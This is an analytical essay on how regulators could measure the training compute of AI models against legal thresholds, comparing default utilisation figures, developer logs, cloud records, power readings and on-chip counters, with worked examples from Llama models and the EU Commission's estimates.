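Proposed treaties set much lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four have numerical thresholds, and three of those include a limit on speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and Aguirre would require one from 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

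The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make an illegally large training run on unmonitored chips take too long to be practical. It does this for the banned runs, since 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the treaty also requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Because the limit restricts computing speed but not running time, the same 16 chips could pass that threshold in about a week at full speed, or in 18 days at 40% utilisation.

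Under the draft treaty's second test, a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The image generator in the Commission's example used A100s with 40 gigabytes each. It would take 53 of these chips to exceed the limit on speed, but only 33 to exceed the limit on memory. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent developers from spreading a run over many small clusters. Their test counts memory directly, whereas memory affects the formula for training compute only through utilisation.

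These limits on speed are standards of the first degree, raw capacity, and are used to decide which clusters to monitor. No regulator is known to prescribe a default utilisation for calculating training compute, although less prominent guidance may do so. The defaults in use come from researchers, who chose them to fill gaps in a database and never had to defend them to a developer whose model was just above the threshold.

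## Measuring compute at a developer's own site

A developer whose model ends up just above the threshold because of a default value will probably ask the regulator to use the developer's own figures. The regulator then has to decide how closely to look. It could accept a few averages from the developer, or it could go as far as requiring a sealed device beside every chip. The main procedures, from least to most intrusive, are:

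| Procedure | Who must cooperate | What the regulator learns | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's aggregated logs | Developer | Chips, hours, utilisation | Yes |
| Cloud provider's records | Cloud provider | Hardware and hours a customer rented | Yes, for rented chips |
| Architecture-based cross-check | Developer | Model size, amount of data, often more of the design | Yes |
| Power readings | Data-centre operator | Energy use, and possibly the model's design if readings are very detailed | Yes for rough checks; only experimentally for counting FLOP |
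| Chip counters | Operator of the chips | Operations, memory use and network traffic of each chip | Yes, but the operator could alter them |
| Sealed counters with signed receipts | Chip maker and operator | Possibly only that the total is below a limit | No |

### The developer's own logs

Erben and colleagues propose that developers keep utilisation logs for the whole training run, along with the MFU and the chips' peak speed in the number format used. Developers would also document the cluster used in each phase, the running time and the assumptions behind their estimate. Erben and colleagues do not estimate what this would cost, but they argue that the extra cost should be small because compute is so expensive that any major developer would track it carefully anyway. The logs reveal the developer's utilisation, which is usually less sensitive than the design of its model.

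Erben and colleagues advise against requiring a separate log for every chip. At one hardware failure every half hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have some 3,600 failures in a 75-day run. Failures leave gaps in the logs, and replacement chips start new logs. Even at one reading per chip per minute, the developer would have to submit almost 11 billion readings. They suggest that regulators accept aggregated figures instead: the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

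These quantities and the peak speed are all the hardware formula needs, but the regulator has to specify how to average them. Suppose 100,000 chips run at 40% utilisation for half the time and 50,000 run at 30% for the other half. The simple averages are 75,000 chips and 35% utilisation, and multiplying them gives a total 4.5% too low. Weighting utilisation by chip-hours gives an average of 36.7% and the correct total.

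Aggregation also makes errors harder to find, so a regulator could request the individual logs for one randomly chosen day. At one reading a minute, the logs would contain 144 million readings, which a computer can easily check against the reported averages.

The regulator can also compare the final figures with the developer's forecast. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, up to two weeks before it starts. By then, a developer knows which cluster it will use, has estimated utilisation from smaller trial runs, and can give a minimum and maximum duration. If it forecasts 40% utilisation for 4,000 H100s over 75 days and later reports 33%, its training compute figure falls from 1.03 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. There can be good reasons for such a drop, but the regulator would know to ask about the lower utilisation.

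Even with better averaging of logs, a regulator that has only the developer's documents can check whether they agree with one another, but not whether they are true. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues also discuss protection for employees who expose false figures.

### The cloud provider's billing and usage records

Many developers rent their chips, so another company has a record of what they used. According to Ansari, cloud providers already collect data for billing, managing their services and detecting fraud, including the hardware configuration, types of chip, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and network traffic. He rates measurement from these records as deployable now. The extra cost should be mainly in reporting, and the regulator does not need to see any code or training data.

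These records measure chip-hours, which still have to be converted into FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest using either the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation or, for more precision, data on the cluster's activity, such as traffic between chips. They treat either result as an upper bound on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the hours for other work. However, an estimate based on an assumed utilisation is an upper bound only if the assumed figure is not too low.

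Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold. On H100s in 16-bit, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.0 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so a warning at half the threshold should come at 3.5 million, or at 2.8 million if utilisation is 50%. The provider's records would make N and L more trustworthy, but the regulator would still have to choose a value for utilisation, U.

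A regulator can also learn little from the records about the purpose of the work. Tens of thousands of chips running on a fast network for several weeks suggest a large training run, and software can make finer distinctions. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Such evidence helps a regulator find runs worth examining, but does not establish which hours belong to a particular model or which of those hours should be counted.

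A developer may rent from several providers, each with records of only part of its compute use, or own its data centre and have no outside provider. Some cloud providers are closely tied to developers or part of the same company, which makes their records less independent. The EU also faces a jurisdiction problem, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof of compliance.

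### Checking against the model's architecture

If the developer discloses the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), the regulator can compare the hardware-based estimate with 6 × P × D. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%, even though roughly 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, for which the simple formula is less accurate. Erben and colleagues therefore consider the simple formula good enough in most cases.

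The check can also show that a cluster ran for longer than the stated compute requires. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about 68 days for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the records of such a cluster showed 140 days of training, the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the other 72 or so days.

The calculation takes almost no effort, and software tools can count a model's operations from its architecture. Disclosure is a greater burden, because if the two estimates differ a lot, the regulator may need to know which parameters are active, how long the training texts were and how data moved between the training phases.

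Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as implausible and therefore as evidence of a developer's non-compliance. They would also count figures that conflict with the developer's other disclosures as evidence. They do not derive the factor of ten, but they explain that a much stricter limit would be unfair because hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two without any fraud.

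Honest mistakes can also compound. A developer might use the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run, which doubles the estimate. If it also assumes 50% utilisation instead of the true 30%, and counts 25% too many hours, the result is more than four times too high. Such an error needs correcting, but it does not prove that anyone meant to deceive the regulator.

A factor of ten is nevertheless much too generous for deciding whether a model has passed a threshold. An estimate that is too low by a factor of three can put a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP below the EU's threshold. The regulator should therefore ask about much smaller gaps, and Erben and colleagues allow it to request the inputs and a detailed justification for each estimate. The factor of ten makes more sense as the point at which the regulator starts to suspect a violation than as a measurement tolerance.

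Even when two estimates differ by a normal amount, the way they are averaged can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 differ by less than a factor of two. Their geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold of 10^25. The measurement guidance annexed to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A regulator that combines two estimates therefore has to choose the type of mean in advance.

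Agreement between the estimates can also be misleading, because a developer that derived its MFU from P and D will get matching estimates even when both P and D are wrong. A useful cross-check needs at least one figure from another source, such as chip-hours from a cloud provider.

Erben and colleagues suggest energy as another source, since the AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. The most powerful version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 4,000 of them use at most about 5 gigawatt-hours in 75 days. Cooling and the rest of the servers might double that. If the developer documented 20 gigawatt-hours for this run, it probably used more chips or ran them for longer than it declared.

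The regulator can roughly estimate a model's pre-training compute from its test results, without the developer's help, because larger training runs tend to produce models with better results. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks, for instance on models that developers declare to be clearly below the threshold. Better training methods weaken the relationship over time, so an unexpectedly good result is a reason to ask questions but doesn't establish how much compute was used.

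### Estimating FLOP from power readings

Data centres already meter their electricity. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An inspector could infer from that figure that hundreds of chips were running, but not how many operations they performed or whether they were training a model or simulating the climate.

To turn energy into FLOP, someone has to determine how much energy an operation takes. In 2026 a researcher tried this on two linked Nvidia V100s, a type of chip introduced in 2017. In its simplest form, the method uses this formula:

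C = (E − W × t) / J

E is the energy the chips used above their idle level, and t is the running time. W is the extra power that any job draws regardless of how much it calculates, and J is the energy per operation. Suppose the chips draw 500 watts above idle for 1,000 seconds, so E is 500,000 joules. If W is 100 watts, 400,000 joules are left for calculation. At 4 joules per trillion operations, the chips performed 10^17 FLOP.

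The site supplies E and t, while W and J come from calibration on jobs whose FLOP count is already known. To calibrate, the researcher wrote a script that trained small language models on random tokens in a 16-bit format, with a complete copy of the model on each chip. The script varied properties such as model size and text length. Of 91 configurations, 88 kept both chips active at least 80% of the time, and the researcher ran each of these 88 ten times. Software counted the true number of operations from the dimensions of the matrices the chips multiplied.

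The researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 different random splits. The original version used power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips, and had a median error of 15.1%. Leaving out the traffic made no difference. Using only power reduced the median error to 12.9%, perhaps because the other measurements added more noise than information.

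A small neural network then reduced the error to 10.4%, just above the researcher's target of 10%. This best result again relied on memory activity and traffic as well as power. Workloads the researcher designed to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%, and the worst made it underestimate compute by 41%.

An earlier experiment by the same researcher used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from Nvidia that draws at most 25 watts. Of 26 configurations, 21 passed the 80% test. The researcher calibrated on 14 of those and tested on the other 7, again with 200 random splits. The mean error was 4.5%, and overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, but 59% of the splits contained at least one job with an error above 10%.

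The two results do not show that the error grows with the size of the system, and they do not support extrapolation to 4,000 chips, let alone 100,000. The Jetson figure is a mean and the V100 figures are medians, the Jetson used 32-bit numbers, and the V100 experiment covered a wider range of models.

A median error of 12.9% is well within the Commission's 30% margin, although half the errors are larger. A longer training run would not necessarily reduce them. Random noise in the readings averages out over weeks, but if the estimator underestimates compute by 20% for a particular model design, it will probably do so throughout training.

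### What small, old chips cannot show

Frontier developers usually divide a model among many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. In the V100 experiment, each chip held the whole model and only had to combine its updates with those of one other chip. The results are therefore weak evidence about clusters in which thousands of chips wait for one another, fail and restart. The experiment also did not cover 8-bit training or text generation. It used jobs that kept the chips busy, which excluded some of the inefficient operation that makes utilisation hard to predict.

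J may also differ between a model that learns from real text and one that trains briefly on random tokens, because the two process different numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100s that support a more general objection: energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, so there is no fixed conversion from energy to operations, and power alone constrains the amount of compute only weakly.

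Both experiments used sensors built into the hardware, which the operator's own software reads. An independent inspector would prefer an external meter, but a meter for the whole building also registers cooling, storage and other computers. Meters on individual servers would reduce this problem, but they would need installation and maintenance, and neither experiment estimated what that would cost at a large site.

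More detailed readings raise a further concern, because an inspector who records fast changes in a chip's power or emissions might learn things that the developer has good reason to keep secret. Kimpson and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A monthly energy total, by contrast, reveals very little.

A related experiment used the current of a newer chip to identify the type of work rather than count operations. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. A statistical model fitted to recordings of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of five-second intervals that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

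That result depended on good reference recordings from the operator's own hardware. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor sounded an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. That fault is easy to notice, but other faults in the reference caused the monitor to miss training without raising any alarm. An inspector should therefore test the monitor with a job known to be training.

The energy reading comes from the developer's own site, but converting it into FLOP depends on a standard, much as the hardware formula depends on a default utilisation when nobody has measured U. Someone has to choose the calibration jobs, count their operations and decide which chips and number formats the resulting J applies to. The researcher expected to have to repeat the calibration for any other hardware.

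Regulators need data from developers to set a default utilisation, because it has to reflect how well developers run their clusters. They could measure a standard energy per operation in their own laboratory, but they would have to check that the result holds on site. They would also have to decide whether to count recomputation. If the developer's chips repeat every forward pass and the calibration jobs did not, an otherwise accurate power estimate would overstate the compute that counts under the Commission's rules by a third.

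### Counters on the chips

A more direct method is to read counters built into the chips. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power, according to Ansari. Using them costs less than any other form of on-chip metering because the hardware exists. A regulator would collect the total from each chip and add them up, without having to assume a utilisation rate.

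Interpreting the total would still require the developer's records, because the counters also record recomputation, tests and abandoned experiments.

Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a deceptive operator, but suitable in the near term for domestic regulation where providers cooperate. For anything stricter, a regulator would need a secure way to read the counters and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues note that neither exists yet.

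### Sealed counters with signed receipts

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose enclosing each AI chip together with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. The enclosure would at least make tampering visible. Several chips could also share one enclosure. The device could, for example, record the FLOP used to produce every piece of data that leaves it.

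At the start of a session, the chip restarts to clear its memory, and the device sets its counter to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the device attaches its log. The receiving device adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the higher count for sources already listed.

Each source needs its own entry in the log to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is still small.

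An auditor also needs to know where data from outside the cluster came from, because earlier computation may have produced it. The device could record a digital fingerprint of the data, and an auditor who had inspected the same data could confirm its origin. This would help measure training compute under a cumulative definition, which includes some work done on other chips.

The log does not exactly match any of the legal definitions. It includes whatever could have influenced the result, so it would normally count recomputation. But it could miss a chip that generated only rejected samples and never sent anything on, even though that work may count under the Commission's rules.

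When data leaves the cluster, the device would issue a signed certificate of the compute used, with the log. The recipient could later combine several certificates without counting the same work twice. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the devices could also jointly certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP without disclosing the exact figure. That is all the regulator needs to know about a model below a legal threshold, so this procedure could protect trade secrets best even though it is the most intrusive for the hardware.

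No reliable price exists for these devices. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulation, and 20% with high-level political or corporate support. Ansari reports that a different design, which would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Developing, auditing and maintaining the system would add to the cost of the chip area.

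Time may be the greater obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build such devices into their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, these periods add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Adding devices to existing chips, for example by replacing the network card, would be quicker but might be less secure. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that need research and development.

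Sealing the device would protect the count from later changes but would not make it accurate. Petrie and Aarne leave open how the device would count its own chip's operations. It could read the existing counters, analyse the programs the chip runs, or estimate FLOP from power. If it used power, every signed receipt would depend on the same kind of calibration as the V100 experiment.

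## Calculating the error when efficiency differs between developers

Measuring on site takes money, time and the developer's cooperation, so a regulator should know how wrong a default utilisation can be before paying for anything better. If the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed are correct, utilisation is the only source of error. Let u0 be the default and u the utilisation that the developer really achieved:

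estimate ÷ truth = (N × L × H × u0) ÷ (N × L × H × u) = u0 ÷ u

The size of the cluster and the length of the run cancel out, so the relative error is the same for 1,000 chips as for 100,000. With a default efficiency of 40%, the estimate is twice the true compute for a developer at 20% efficiency and two thirds of the true compute for a developer at 60%.

Under the European Commission's 30% margin, the truth has to lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times the estimate. Dividing by N × L × H turns this into a condition on utilisation:

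0.7 × u0 ≤ u ≤ 1.3 × u0

For a default of 40%, u has to be between 28% and 52%. At 28% the default overstates the true compute by 43%, and at 52% it understates it by 23%. If a regulator instead allowed an error of 30% of the true figure, the limits would be 31% and 57%.

One default utilisation can keep every developer's error within the Commission's margin only if the highest utilisation among them is at most 1.86 times the lowest (1.3 ÷ 0.7). Any default from 38.5% to 42.9% would do this for Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%. For the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give, the default with the smallest worst-case error is the geometric mean, 34.6%, which is still wrong by a factor of 1.73 at both ends.

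Errors in the other quantities multiply with the error in utilisation. If a developer's logged chip-hours are 10% too high, a default utilisation of 40% gives the same result as a default of 44% with accurate logs, and the margin then covers true utilisation from 31% to 57%.

### Who ends up on the wrong side of a threshold

At full speed, 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit takes 2.81 million H100-hours. Dividing this figure by utilisation gives the number of hours needed in practice. If a default utilisation of 40% is applied, every developer is counted as reaching the threshold after 7.0 million H100-hours, regardless of how much computation its chips have done.

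| True utilisation | H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP | True compute when the estimate reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0 million | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 9.4 million | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Suppose a developer at 60% efficiency stops training after 6 million hours. It has used 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate is 8.5 × 10^24, so the regulator misses a model to which the presumption of systemic risk should apply. Another developer, at 20%, stops after 10 million hours. It has used 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate is 1.42 × 10^25, so the presumption applies when it should not. The default therefore favours the more efficient developer, even though its model took almost twice as much compute.

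The default can also make a notification late. With 4,000 chips, the developer at 60% passes 10^25 FLOP on day 49, but the estimate doesn't reach that figure until day 73. The AI Act allows two weeks for notification, so a developer that relied on the default would miss the deadline by at least ten days, even if it kept training until the estimate reached 10^25 FLOP.

A default utilisation (u0) can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if the model's true compute is between 10^25 and (u ÷ u0) × 10^25, where u is the developer's actual utilisation. For utilisation of 20–60% and a default of 40%, this affects models between 5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10^25, is above that range. Its estimate would fall below the threshold only if Meta's chips had run at more than 152% of their peak. Because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, a 40% default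 will always place models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP over the threshold. There is no equivalent lower limit. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would appear to exceed the threshold if its developer's utilisation were below 4%.

The number of models misclassified depends on how many are near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose the true compute of 100 models is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and the default is wrong by a factor of 1.4 for each. About seven models would be misclassified, or more if developers planned their runs to stay just below the threshold. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, but their confidence intervals extend from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to derive a reliable number of borderline cases.

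At the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute that Erben and colleagues report, a frontier developer's models would pass through the affected range, from 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, in about nine months. Smaller developers would continue to enter the range afterwards. The same ratios apply to California's threshold of 10^26, with ten times as many chip-hours.

The EU's one-third limit for modifying someone else's model compares two amounts of compute, so an error in the default utilisation cancels out if both runs had the same utilisation. But if the original took 5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and the modification took 2 million at 20%, using one default for both makes the modification appear to have used 40% of the original's compute. The true share is 20%, so the company would wrongly be treated as a provider.

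### The evidence on utilisation

The size of these errors depends on how much utilisation varies between developers, and there is little public evidence on this. Epoch AI's database gives training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, but MFU for only 63 and HFU for 25.

Erben and colleagues published the range of 20–60% in 2025, but they took it from the 2022 guide by Sevilla and colleagues, who had collected figures from research papers and engineers. Their lowest figure for a large language model was 25%, for OpenAI's GPT-3, and the highest was 62%, for a method Google had developed to spread training over many chips. They also reported one researcher's subjective estimates of 10% for a developer that does not try hard to optimise and 25% for a large project that does.

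The table lists some of these older figures beside more recent ones. For three of Meta's models, utilisation is 6 × P × D divided by the number of operations the chips could have performed at their 16-bit peak.

| Training run | Published | Utilisation | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2021 | 25% | Research paper |
| GShard (Google) | 2021 | 39% | Research paper |
| Language models by researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft | 2021 | 43–52% | Experiments aimed at high utilisation |
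| LaMDA (Google) | By 2022 | 56.5% | Reported by the developer |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta), A100 | 2023 | 43% | Calculated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), H100 | 2024 | 38–43% | Reported by the developer |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta), H100 | 2024 | 11% | Calculated |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta), H100 | 2024 | 5% | Calculated |

The two lowest figures are probably too low, because 6 × P × D leaves out some of the work the chips did. Even without them, the figures for GPT-3 and LaMDA differ by a factor of 2.3, more than the 1.86 that a common default can cover.

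All these figures are at least two years old, and none covers 8-bit training or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Developers have since become more secretive. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that only DeepSeek, among the companies with models specialised in reasoning, had shared detailed information about its training. A regulator setting a default today would therefore be extrapolating from older methods.

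Sparse models, like 8-bit training, probably lower utilisation. They perform fewer operations for each parameter that the chips store and move, so the chips are likely to spend more time waiting. Better engineering raises utilisation. Epoch AI found that utilisation had grown by a factor of 1.1 a year among the 22 models for which it had estimates, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.0 (no growth) to 1.2. If 30% was right in 2022, growth of 1.1 a year would make it 44% by 2026, and the old default would understate compute by almost a third.

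In principle, a regulator could predict the utilisation of each run from the model and the cluster instead of using historical averages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the open research problems in verification, and calls for a method that takes a description of the workload and the cluster and estimates the best MFU the developer could achieve. For a developer that ran its chips badly, this estimate would be only an upper limit on the actual utilisation.

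### Differences between phases of one run

Some of the apparent variation in efficiency between developers comes from the mix of work that each one does. Erben and colleagues put post-training, the phases after the long, general pre-training phase, at about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute budget. Suppose another developer divides 10^25 FLOP in the same way, and its H100s run at 40% of peak throughput in pre-training but 20% in post-training, because much of post-training is text generation. Pre-training then takes 5.6 million GPU-hours and post-training 2.8 million, so post-training accounts for a fifth of the compute but a third of the GPU-hours.

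Average utilisation over the whole run is 33%, so a default of 40% gives an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If utilisation in post-training were only 10%, the average would be 25% and the estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The error would then exceed the Commission's margin, even though the default is exactly right for pre-training.

This effect used to be small, as in the case of Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate, in what they call an educated guess, that its supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Even if fine-tuning had run at a tenth of the utilisation of pre-training, it would have lowered the average only from 40% to about 37%. A default utilisation fitted to runs of this kind will overstate the compute of developers that now use more of it for reinforcement learning, and the error will be largest for those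 that use the largest share.

Mixing MFU and HFU also distorts comparisons between developers. If the 63 MFU values and 25 HFU values in Epoch AI's database came from 88 identical runs, each with an MFU of 40% and an HFU of 53%, their average would be 44%. Epoch AI stores the two in separate columns and recommends MFU where it is available. Many older publications only mention "utilisation", so some of the variation between their figures may come from different definitions.

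### Reported or assumed?

An assumed utilisation can easily be mistaken for a measured one. Epoch AI's entry for Llama 2 70B estimates training compute in two ways. The first multiplies 1,720,320 A100-hours by the chip's peak speed and a utilisation of 40%, which was apparently assumed, and gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The second uses the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, and gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

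The entry also records an MFU of 0.4191975017, which is exactly 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the number of operations the A100s could have done at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Since 8.1 × 10^23 is about halfway between the two estimates, about half of the recorded MFU seems to come from the 40% assumed in the first estimate. The count of operations alone would give 43%, so the difference is harmless here, but only because 40% was a good guess.

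The same doubt applies to the 23 models for which Erben and colleagues compared the two methods. The estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. R², the share of the variation in one set of estimates that the other accounts for, was 0.897. Erben and colleagues conclude that the methods produce similar results when all the necessary information is available.

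They write that the providers had "disclosed the necessary details", but don't specify whether those details included utilisation. If the details did, the comparison doesn't test a default, because a reported MFU is usually calculated from the architecture-based count. If Epoch AI filled in utilisation from comparable models, the factor of 1.4 includes the error of an assumed value. But that value could vary between models, whereas a regulator's default would be the same for everyone in a category.

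An average factor of 1.4 is also close to the limit of the Commission's permitted margin of error. If the developer reports the higher estimate and the lower one is true, the error is 29% of the reported figure, just within the margin. If the developer reports the lower estimate and the higher one is true, the error is 40%, which is outside it.

The standard deviation suggests that the two estimates differed by much more for some models. Suppose each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, so none is below 1. If the highest ratio is M, the variance cannot exceed (M − 1.4) × (1.4 − 1). A standard deviation of 0.68 then requires M to be about 2.5 or higher. At least one of the 23 models would therefore exceed the maximum difference of a factor of two that Erben and colleagues give elsewhere, citing the 2022 guide. Sevilla and colleagues found no difference above a factor of 1.7,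 but they compared only "a few models".

Alternatively, Erben and colleagues may have always divided the same type of estimate by the other. In that case, the average of 1.4 would point to a bias, with one method giving results about 40% higher on average. Regulators would have to treat such a bias differently from scatter in both directions.

The high R² does not show that individual estimates are accurate, because it also depends on how widely the models differ in size. If R² was calculated on logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an R² of 0.897 would still leave a typical scatter of about a factor of two around the fitted line. That scatter is small enough for plotting a trend over many years, but too large for deciding whether a model is above or below 10^25.

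### The Commission's largest example

The Commission assumed an efficiency of 50% when it converted the 370,000 H100-hours used to train "Model H", a language model, into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For this model, the assumed efficiency may be wrong by a factor of ten. The Commission does not name the model, but its description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model released in September 2024 whose documentation page lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip.

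According to Meta, the model has 1.23 billion parameters and learned from up to 9 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is therefore:

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the Commission's figure. The chips could have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed, so the implied utilisation is 5%. Model H has the highest training compute of the eight models that the Commission used to justify its threshold of 10^23. With the new figure, it would have the lowest and would fall below the threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on this example, because five of the other models exceed it by the architecture-based method.

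Lack of skill is unlikely to explain Meta's 5% utilisation, since the company reported 38–43% for a much larger model in the same year. Llama 3.2 3B, listed on the same page, helps narrow down the cause. It has 3.21 billion parameters, and its training used the same stated amount of data and 460,000 H100-hours. The architecture-based estimate of its compute is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies 11% utilisation.

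The larger model needed 1.07 × 10^23 more FLOP than the smaller one and took 90,000 more hours. Utilisation for this additional work alone is 33%, which is ordinary. If the hours increase linearly with the number of parameters, each run included about 314,000 hours that did not depend on model size. Two models are very little evidence for a linear relationship, and Meta's token count is only an upper limit. But the pattern fits a large block of other work, or of waiting, better than it fits chips that were inefficient throughout.

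Distillation is the most obvious candidate. Meta trained both models partly to imitate the logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens) of two larger teacher models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running the teachers takes the same compute whatever the size of the student. At 40% utilisation, 314,000 hours would be enough to run both teachers over almost a third of the 9 trillion tokens.

Meta lists 86,000 hours of logit generation separately from the training hours. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could run both teachers on less than a quarter of the tokens in that time. So either Meta used the teachers for only part of the data, or the training hours include some of the teachers' work. The chips may also have spent time waiting for stored logits, which would lower utilisation without adding operations.

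Pruning, the removal of parameters from a trained model, is another possible cause. Meta used distillation after pruning to recover lost performance, so some of the hours may have gone into training the model while it was still larger. This cannot be the whole explanation at normal utilisation. To reach 40% utilisation, the model would have needed an average of 9.8 billion parameters over all 9 trillion tokens, more than the smaller of its two teachers has.

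Long texts add operations that 6 × P × D leaves out, but even if these doubled the total, utilisation would rise only to 10%. The token count covers only pre-training, while the training hours may also include later phases, in which Meta generated answers and selected the best for further training.

The correct figure depends on what the chips were doing. If they were idle, 6.6 × 10^22 is about right and the Commission's estimate is ten times too high. If they were running the teacher models, they performed far more operations than that, and Erben and colleagues would count the extra operations. The Commission's narrower definition for the 10^23 threshold does not make clear whether a teacher's forward passes contribute directly to parameter updates.

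The example also shows that a developer's utilisation on past runs is a poor guide to its next run. All four Llama models in the table come from Meta, and their utilisation ranges from 5% to 43%, a wider spread than Erben and colleagues give for the whole industry. A regulator that measured Llama 3.1 and applied the result to Llama 3.2 1B would have overstated the smaller model's compute about eightfold. "Per-developer" measurement therefore has to cover each run individually, with separate hours for each kind of work.

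### Random error and bias

How much these errors matter also depends on whether the regulator is estimating a total for many developers or making a decision about one. Suppose 25 developers use equal numbers of H100-hours, and their utilisation varies independently around an average of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the regulator assumes 40% utilisation for every developer, the typical error for one developer is a quarter of the estimate. The typical error for all 25 combined is only a twentieth of the estimate, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. The random error in such a total, relative to its size, shrinks with the square root of the number of developers.

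Bias in the default efficiency does not shrink as the number of developers grows. If the true average is 45%, a default of 40% understates total compute by 11%, even across 2,500 developers. This average is weighted by capacity, so a developer with ten times the chip-hours counts ten times as much. A simple average over published runs can therefore be biased even if every figure in it is correct.

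A default utilisation figure can become biased in several ways. It becomes outdated as engineering improves, or when many developers adopt 8-bit training or reinforcement learning at about the same time. Developers' errors are then no longer independent and do not cancel out. A regulator might also fit the default to HFU and use it where the law requires MFU. Developers that publish their utilisation may be the ones with high utilisation, which would make a default based on their figures too high for the rest.

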